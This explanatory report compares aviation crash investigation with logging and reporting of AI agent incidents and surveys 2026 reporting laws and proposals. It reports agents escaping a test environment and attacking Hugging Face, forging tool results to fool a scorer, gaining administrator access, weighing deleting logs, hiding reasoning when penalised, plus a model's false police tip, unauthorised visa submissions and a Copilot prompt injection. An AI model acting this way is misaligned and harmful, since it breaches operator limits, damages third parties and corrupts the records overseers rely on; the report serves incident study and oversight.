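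In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to let airlines wait longer before the first detailed inspection of the lugs and other parts. The FAA raised the limit from 19,900 to 29,260 cycles, each a take-off and a landing. Funk (2026) writes in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* that Boeing had by then received reports of seven bearing failures, all on aircraft well below the old limit. The aircraft with the cracked lug in 2007 had flown only 6,058 cycles. The one that crashed had flown 21,043, so the old rule would already have required that inspection.

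UPS, Boeing and the company that maintained the aircraft disagree about what the letters required. Boeing had put a better inspection of the bearing into the maintenance manual, but not into the approved schedule, which would have made it compulsory. UPS had its contractor check for corrosion but not for a failed bearing. UPS argues that it relied on Boeing's statement that flight safety was not at risk. That is fair as far as the lugs are concerned, since UPS could not have known about damage that Boeing had not described. But Boeing had told UPS in the 2011 letter that these bearings broke, and the better inspection would have cost little compared with the price of an aircraft.

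After the crash, UPS inspected the rest of its 26 MD-11s and found broken rings on three. It then retired all its MD-11s. FedEx resumed flying its own in May 2026 on condition that it replace the bearings every 4,000 cycles. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator who signed the 2013 audit of ASIAS, thinks that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company all had some part in the crash. LEX18 reported that the NTSB had not published its final report on the cause by the first anniversary.

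On the evidence so far, Boeing's analysis of the lugs failed first, and others could not correct it because relevant information was not disclosed to them. An FAA official told the hearing that information about the cracked lug never reached the agency's review, and that the outcome "might very well have been different" if it had. One broken bearing also went unreported, but the earlier cases contained enough to show the danger.

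### What the three cases have in common

None of these three disasters happened because a recorder was missing, but that partly reflects the choice of cases, since in all three the information is known to have existed. The lost audio from the San Francisco near miss and the missing recordings of the Jeju Air flight's last minutes were failures of collection, and choosing cases like these would make recording look more important. Three crashes also can't show how often warnings fail, because a warning that people act on usually leaves nothing to investigate.

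In each case, though, somebody had decided early that a hazard was tolerable, and others relied on that decision without re-examining it. The FAA assumed that nearly all crews could handle the MAX's software, and that pilots near Washington would see each other. UPS accepted Boeing's conclusion about the bearings, and the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's analysis when it relaxed the inspections. If Boeing had sent the measurements of the damaged lugs along with its conclusion, an engineer at UPS or FedEx might have questioned that conclusion.

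Someone would still have had to find time to read the reports. Boeing alone sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year, and only 50 to 100 of them lead to an airworthiness directive. The report on the 2007 bearing failure did not lead to one.

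## What would a flight recorder for an AI system have to hold?

Regulators have published exact lists of what an airliner must record, but people who build and study AI systems are still working out what those systems should record. The question matters most for AI agents, which use software tools such as web browsers and payment accounts to carry out tasks in many steps.

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a hotel room in Lisbon for under €150. The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called scaffolding. The scaffolding sends the model the request, together with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). The model writes some reasoning and a call to a web search tool. The scaffolding runs the search and returns the results to the model, which writes another tool call, and so on until the agent has paid for a room. An agent log is the stored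 record of these inputs, outputs, tool calls and results.

If the agent pays €900, the log may not fully explain why, though it is the obvious place to start looking.

### Three kinds of evidence

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer trained or built the agent, such as training that rewarded completed bookings and ignored the price, so the same fault can affect every user. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague request or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did, such as treating the price of one night as the price of the whole stay. The term "cognitive" does not imply that agents think like people.

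One failure can have causes from all three groups. To find them, investigators need three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it includes | Causes it can reveal | Nearest thing in aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, pages and files the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, and the times | All three groups | Flight data and cockpit audio |
| System documentation and access | Training methods, the exact version, changes between versions, and use of the model for reruns | Mainly system factors, though reruns can help with all three | Type design and maintenance records |
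| Tool information | The agent's tools, their versions, permissions, errors and state | Contextual factors | Equipment records, including those of airports and air traffic control |

In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal a user's confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public accounts do not show whether the model mistook those instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two mistakes would probably need different fixes, and a log with the email, the model's reasoning and its output might show which one occurred.

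Documentation matters most when an update causes the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model, which then began flattering its users. The log of any one conversation would show the flattery but not its cause. To find the cause, investigators would need a record of what OpenAI had changed. Even OpenAI, which had such a record, could only suggest that several changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

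Information about an agent's tools helps when the agent worked properly but something around it did not. Suppose a customer service agent looks up each caller's past orders before giving advice, but the order system limits lookups per hour. Once the agent reaches the limit, it gives generic advice. The agent's own log might contain only a failed lookup, while the order system's records would show why it failed.

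### Where the match with aircraft records is poor

The comparison with a flight data recorder works fairly well for actions. An agent's tool calls resemble the pilots' control inputs, and the results resemble the aircraft's response. But an airliner's measurements come from many separate sensors, and investigators can check them against each other because they know how aircraft behave. An agent's log is mostly text, with no standard list of contents. If a tool returns a false result, the other entries may all be consistent with it.

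An agent's written reasoning is the closest equivalent to cockpit audio, since both can help explain why something happened. It is often much more detailed than what pilots say aloud, but it is also stranger evidence, because the developer's training shapes what the model writes.

A model's training records describe every copy of the model, so they are closer to an aircraft type's design documents than to maintenance records, which normally describe one aircraft. A mistake in training is like a design fault shared by a whole fleet. This gives outsiders a stronger reason to want the records, but it also gives the developer a stronger commercial reason to keep them private.

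An agent usually keeps running after it does something harmful, and its developer keeps deleting old logs. The evidence can therefore disappear before anyone asks for it, as the cockpit audio did after the San Francisco near miss.

### Why a complete log may not be enough

A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, so an investigator who repeats a task may get a different result. If an agent takes 200 steps and has a 99% chance of repeating each one, the chance of repeating the whole sequence is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Changes to websites and the replacement of old models also make a task harder to repeat.

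Ezell and colleagues want developers to record the exact model version and settings, including the seed that fixes the random choices, and to give investigators access to the same version in serious cases. Reruns would then match the original more closely, though small differences in how computers order their arithmetic can still change the outcome. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, an investigator would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

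The ability to rerun an incident is still a great advantage over aviation. A company that has kept the model can come very close to repeating the incident 3,000 times with slightly different instructions, which investigators can't do with an aircraft crash.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually drives its answer. Training can make this worse. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. Critics of 25-hour cockpit recordings feared a similar effect on pilots. A developer that wants to use the reasoning as evidence therefore has to be careful about penalising what it finds there.

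Different companies may also hold different parts of the record. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, distinguishes the developer that trains a model, the deployer that runs it and the user who sends it requests. In the Lisbon example, the developer might hold the training records, a travel company the agent log, and the hotel its own record of the booking. The hotel's record is particularly useful because neither the agent nor the travel company wrote it. If the log shows a booking for one night but the hotel received a request for six, investigators know to check how the request was logged and sent.

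Privacy is another concern, because a log good enough for an investigation may contain the user's passport number, medical questions or business plans. Ansari notes that monitoring each request affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting an edited log in the incident report and letting investigators request a fuller one.

The amount of private data also depends on how long companies keep it. As of 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues recommend restricting who qualifies for that option. They also recommend a fixed initial storage period, which a company would extend if something went wrong, and longer storage for risky work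 such as financial decisions. This seems a sensible compromise, but it only works if someone notices the problem before the initial period ends.

Finally, an agent with enough access to a computer may be able to alter its own log, which no pilot can do with a flight data recorder in the tail. The basic remedy is to send each entry immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but no changes. The company can also calculate a short digital fingerprint from each entry and the fingerprint before it. If someone later changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the ones that follow. Someone who controlled the whole system could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company needs to keep a copy of the latest one elsewhere.

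These measures protect entries after the system has stored them, but do nothing about entries that were already false. Investigators encountered that problem in the summer of 2026.

### The evidence from Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. This was a control incident, an event in which an AI agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits.

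Hugging Face had the first useful record. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses AI to sort security alerts detected the intrusion, and the company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face rebuilt the actions from logs on an outside computing service that the attacking agents had used, and matched them with its own logs.

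OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after it ended. According to OpenAI's technical report, published that August, the company was investigating strange activity on its own network when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also seen the same account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own evidence. Neither company's records alone were enough to establish all this, which is a good argument for keeping logs on the systems that agents access.

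OpenAI also invited three researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked mainly from two sources:

- more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on an improvised message board
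- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

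Reading the agents' reasoning changed the explanation of why they did it. Hugging Face had inferred from their actions that they wanted to steal the test answers, and OpenAI also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

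Hiding the answers better would help prevent theft, but an agent with an impossible task would still have a reason to look for a way around the scoring.

### How good was the record?

Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their transcripts were by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest disappeared when the agents' working environments reset and wiped the recent history.

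The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Crash investigators similarly use radio calls to align two recorders. An airliner's recorders make that alignment fairly easy, and OpenAI could make it similarly easy to time agents' actions by storing the time of each one in the transcript.

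The tampering was more worrying. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had created false entries by making a tool appear to do something it had not done. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious trials. In the reasoning they read, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, never a human investigator. Agents also wrote about deleting logs from their own environments, but recognised that these were not the copies that counted.

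OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it gave the researchers. The tool may have returned false results that OpenAI's system then stored correctly, just as a flight data recorder would store false readings from a broken sensor.

There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days. The researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart. The researchers did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Using a different company's model for some of the work would have been a useful check, though OpenAI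 might have been reluctant to share the transcripts with that company.

Several things remained unknown:

- **The sudden stop.** Many agents ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and the researchers could not find out why.
- **The main model's other behaviour.** OpenAI had encrypted the research model and locked it away, so the researchers could not test what it would do in slightly different circumstances.
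- **Later changes to the messages.** Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered much, but could not rule it out.
- **How training produced the behaviour.** OpenAI reviewed its own training records and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more serious during one training run. The outside researchers had no mandate to check this.

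AI investigators' main advantage over crash investigators is that they can run the system again. Locking up the model was a reasonable safety precaution, but it took that advantage away. A secure laboratory with no network connection would have let outsiders run the model safely.

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the seven questions in advance. It could remove non-public information from the researchers' report, and it limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted the narrow period. The researchers took no fee and stood by their conclusions, but said that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted the report. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, asked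 for access like the NTSB's.

A better log would not necessarily have prevented the intrusion. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to the same kind of test but decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on.

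OpenAI has since introduced automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents were explicit about their plans, but OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for.

The investigation also shows why keeping logs for 30 days may not be enough. Agents posted the first message of this kind on 12 May, 69 days before OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. OpenAI still had its internal records from May, but a company that automatically deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost them.

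### What self-driving cars already record

Some AI systems already have compulsory recorders. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate a car on certain roads without the driver's constant attention. In countries that apply the regulation, a car with such a system must have a device that stores:

- when the system switches on or off
- when it asks the driver to take over
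- when it begins an emergency manoeuvre
- when it detects a collision or a severe failure.

Each entry has a date and time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. The manufacturer has to protect the data against tampering and make sure investigators can still retrieve them after a crash of a specified severity. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.

The record that Regulation 157 requires mainly shows whether the car or the person was driving, and shows little about why the car did what it did. In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to a bicycle to an unknown object. With each change, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict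 that she would cross the car's path. Investigators learned this from Uber's test data, which were much more detailed than the entries the regulation requires.

A short list of this kind could still be useful for AI agents. It might cover the model version, the agent's permissions, any approval from a person and any attempt to exceed a limit. It would contain much less private information than a full log, so companies could keep it for years. It would help show which company's agent had done something, though probably not why.

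The United States has concentrated on crash reports. A Standing General Order from NHTSA, the road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed together. A 2025 amendment extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones, from one day to five. The order does not specify what the car must record.

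The number of crashes a car manufacturer reports depends partly on its equipment. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data will hear about more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, and will look worse in the totals even if its cars are equally safe. NHTSA warns readers about this. AI developers would have the same problem if a law required them to report incidents but let each developer decide how much to log.

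A company can also leave things out of a report. In October 2023, a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. In 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The car's cameras had filmed the crash, but the order required Cruise to send NHTSA a written report, not the recording.

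## Who must report AI incidents today, and who learns from the reports?

An American car company must report a serious crash to the road safety regulator if its automated driving system was on, but a developer whose AI agent breaks into another company's computer systems may have no duty under American AI law to tell anyone.

The European Union and California already require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. All three focus on severe harm. The reports go to government offices, and other developers learn little from them.

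Researchers often use "incident" more broadly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, counts any event that caused or could have caused harm as an incident. It noted that "AI incident" still had no agreed definition in July 2025.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU threshold, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act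 (SB-53)* (2025).

| | EU, most capable general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | The same | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | Largely the same as California's |
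| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national product safety regulator | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services or, in imminent danger, an authority such as the police | DIGIT, a new state office |
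| Start date | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Near misses | Not required | Not required | Only under the deception trigger | Only under the deception trigger |
| What competitors learn | Developers have no routine duty to share lessons | The same | A yearly anonymous summary from 2027 | A yearly report from the office |

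The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. It defines "without undue delay" as two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

These periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident or, in New York, when it determines that one has happened. American aircraft manufacturers have similar freedom to decide when their 24 hours begin. A developer that rarely checks its logs could meet every deadline and still report an incident months after it happened.

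California's penalties are small for large AI developers. The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million while the bill was going through, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and the state catches one concealed incident in ten. The fine would have to be about $50 million before reporting became the cheaper choice.

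Illinois legislators passed a law, SB 315, in 2026. It requires outside audits of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. An auditor might find an incident that the developer had overlooked or played down. California's legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 to win over its opponents.

None of these laws deals well with models that anyone can download. The developer of such a model can't see what people do with their copies. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between machines. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticize the RAISE Act for handling downloadable models poorly. They want reports from companies along the whole supply chain, including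 those that deploy agents, and rules that depend on an agent's autonomy and tools as well as on the computing power used to train it.

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

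Most of SB 53's reporting triggers clearly did not apply. The triggers for theft and loss of control require an injury, and the agents injured nobody. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and nobody has suggested that the damage to Hugging Face came close to that amount.

The deception trigger is less clear, because it requires no injury. The text that the California Legislature passed exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed that test to measure how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. Outside researchers later found that agents had forged tool results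 to fool the automatic scorer, so one could argue that the exception did not apply. The state would still have had to decide that this deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, and the researchers published their findings after the hearing.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents got into another company's systems, so California's threshold excludes some real intrusions as well as near misses.

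State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but called for a stronger SB 53 after the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

OpenAI did notify authorities in the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research group GovAI. But EU law did not require an independent investigation or require OpenAI to share what it had learned with other developers.

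### What developers tell one another

Six large American companies have had a private way to share such lessons since March 2025. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Their agreement covers three subjects, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

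- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- threats from people who try to steal models or tamper with them
- dangerous capabilities, including those that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or let a model act autonomously.

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve a test or repair a weakness. This restriction should reassure companies that worry about helping rivals commercially. The Forum also had to design the exchange to comply with antitrust law, since regulators may suspect collusion when competitors share information.

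In slides for a government workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting. It thinks near misses should generally be reported through voluntary channels. If the legal triggers for reporting are too broad, officials may receive so many reports that they miss the important ones. Companies may also stop warning one another if a warning could create a legal duty to tell the government.

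The worry about volume is reasonable, since very few of Boeing's reports to the FAA lead to a binding order. But the FAA handles the volume by sorting the reports, and Boeing still has to send them. The worry about discouraging private warnings is better founded, though legislators could address it by requiring a report whenever an incident occurs, whether or not the company has told anyone else.

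Outsiders can't easily judge how well the exchange works. The Forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies in its first year, but does not describe them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the exchange is used.

In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, as Matias and Zhang point out. The public announcement seems to have prompted them to look, 16 months after the private exchange began. The Forum's members could not, however, have shared incidents that they had not noticed.

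### SAFE, the proposal modelled on NASA

On 4 August 2026, a much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance has more than 120 members, including the chip maker Nvidia, the security company CrowdStrike and Hugging Face itself. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, is collecting comments on the draft. Its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots as an example to learn from.

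Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report. The list includes cases where an AI system:

- enters or exploits another organisation's system without permission
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Members would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts, tool calls and the agent's permissions. They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible; Cybersecurity Dive mentions a limit of 72 hours for customers. Members would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. They would publish preliminary facts within 30 days, where appropriate, and provide an update on their repairs within 90.

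The Hugging Face attack would easily have qualified as a reportable event. According to the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report even if its agent had treated the target as part of a simulation. The deadlines would not have made OpenAI act any faster. It linked its agents to the attack on Monday 20 July and disclosed the link publicly on Tuesday, three days before its report would have been due. Other members would have benefited most, because SAFE would look for failures that recur at several companies and recommend ways to prevent them.

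In its reporting system, NASA reads only written reports and leaves accidents and flight recorders to other agencies. SAFE's supporters describe this system loosely. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that it lets experts investigate incidents with flight recorder data, and compared the recorder to the software that surrounds an agent. The Linux Foundation says that the system analyses accidents. SAFE would combine confidential reports with detailed logs. That may be a good idea, but NASA's success does not show that the combination will work.

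Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, has used NASA's system. Another radio call blocked part of a controller's instruction, and he flew into the corner of restricted airspace believing he had permission. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he says he was willing to report this because NASA is a public body with no power to punish him and no commercial stake. The participating organisations would run SAFE, and governments could only observe. The draft asks for independent governance that no one company controls, but Accascina also wants public institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons. He would keep each report confidential and publish the lessons by default, as NASA does.

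Pilots who report to NASA also get some protection from penalties, but SAFE offers companies no formal legal protection. Its organisers hope firms will take part anyway, because security teams already share information about attacks. Firms may be less willing to share with SAFE, since they would often be reporting that their own agent had attacked someone else, whereas a company that shares news of an attack is usually the victim.

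### The federal practices and the White House

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", throughout.

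Its most useful contribution may be an official definition of a control incident. The definition covers an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" even if they affect nobody outside the company, and the limits those actions breach can include measures meant to ensure human oversight. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

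*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face incident was both. Another case was only a control incident. Between May and August 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. It should have used a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The model went beyond the limits of its task without breaching anyone's security.

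The agencies count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Suppose the agent that was booking a hotel in Lisbon sends €5,000 to a stranger. This could be a control incident if nobody told it to, but not if it was following hidden instructions on a web page, because the agencies would treat the payment as instructed. The customer loses €5,000 in both cases, and the company may need days to find out which one happened. The distinction helps engineers choose a repair, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to report.

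Several of the practices address weaknesses in the evidence from Hugging Face, where the transcripts had no timestamps and investigators relied on one of the models involved in the attack. The National Law Review recommends that organisations keep tamper-resistant logs with the time of each action, and preserve the model as far as an investigation needs it. It also recommends that they have people verify the key facts and use models from a different family to check the analysis.

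Organisations should also notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. After meeting their existing legal duties, they should tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. The last practice is to give the public details as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices are voluntary, but a lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. A company that ignored them might therefore lose money in court.

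In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga complains that the agencies wrote for developers and neglected their victims. He argues that affected organisations should monitor the accounts and access permissions that agents use, because the agents don't write those records. He has a commercial interest in this advice, but Hugging Face's own logs were crucial in July. NIST plans further work on deployed agents. It will also set up a group to exchange lessons and examine how organisations should share evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

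The White House has promised a stronger reporting requirement. On 4 October, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Within days the group said that reporting incidents and repairing the harm was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that nobody had explained how the government would monitor compliance or what the penalty would be.

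The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents. Clayton has cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The group has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to send its recommendations to the president.

A reporting duty with penalties would normally need a law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill with transparency rules similar to California's and New York's and regular audits by licensed outsiders, who would have judged whether a company's precautions were good enough and whether it followed them. For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws on developing AI models. A narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, includes incident reporting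 and would still override some state law. A separate Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### How long disclosure has taken

A TechRadar contributor counted roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. He thinks the true number is over 80, and that about half of the incidents affected somebody outside the company. In several of them, the people affected did not hear about it for months.

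| Incident | Time before disclosure | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | 8 days after the attack ended | Hugging Face detected it and published first, on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July. |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Over 72 days | Anthropic found it in late September and told the police in early October. |
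| OpenAI's agents breach an Australian government health portal | 84 days | OpenAI notified Australia. |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies, May | About four months | Google confirmed it. |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German website, May | About four months | Reuters reported it in September. |
| An Anthropic model submits visa applications, May and August | Up to five months | Anthropic told the government and disclosed it publicly in October. |

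OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident soon after learning of it. On 21 July, the company said it was releasing preliminary findings to help others defend themselves, in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Hugging Face followed with a detailed timeline on 27 July, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

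In the Philadelphia case, nearly all the delay came before Anthropic noticed the false tip. Its model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic detected it 72 days later. The police complained about how long this had taken. California's 15-day reporting deadline would have started only at detection, so shortening it would have made almost no difference. To reduce the delay, Anthropic would have had to check its test records sooner.

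Long delays can also destroy evidence. Many organisations keep their security logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar's contributor. An organisation that hears about a breach 84 days after it happened has less than a week to save its own record of what the agent did, and if it hears after four months, the record may already be gone.

These cases can't show how long a typical incident stays hidden, because the list includes only those that somebody eventually disclosed. The Hugging Face incident may have become public quickly because the victim was an AI company with its own automated defences. A police department, by contrast, has little reason to suspect that an AI system sent a plausible tip.

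### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's brief responds to these gaps with seven recommendations for American states and the EU:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
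6. Try out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Extending reporting requirements to training and testing would probably matter most, since nearly all the known incidents of 2026 began there. Developers often turn off some safeguards for tests, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack, and they test models more capable than any the public can use. A law that applies only after a model's release would not cover these periods.

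Requiring independent investigations would change who decides what investigators examine. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, or how well it had investigated and fixed the failures. Their report covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the report but told Mission Local that it hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation. An investigator with legal powers could also have examined those organisational failures.

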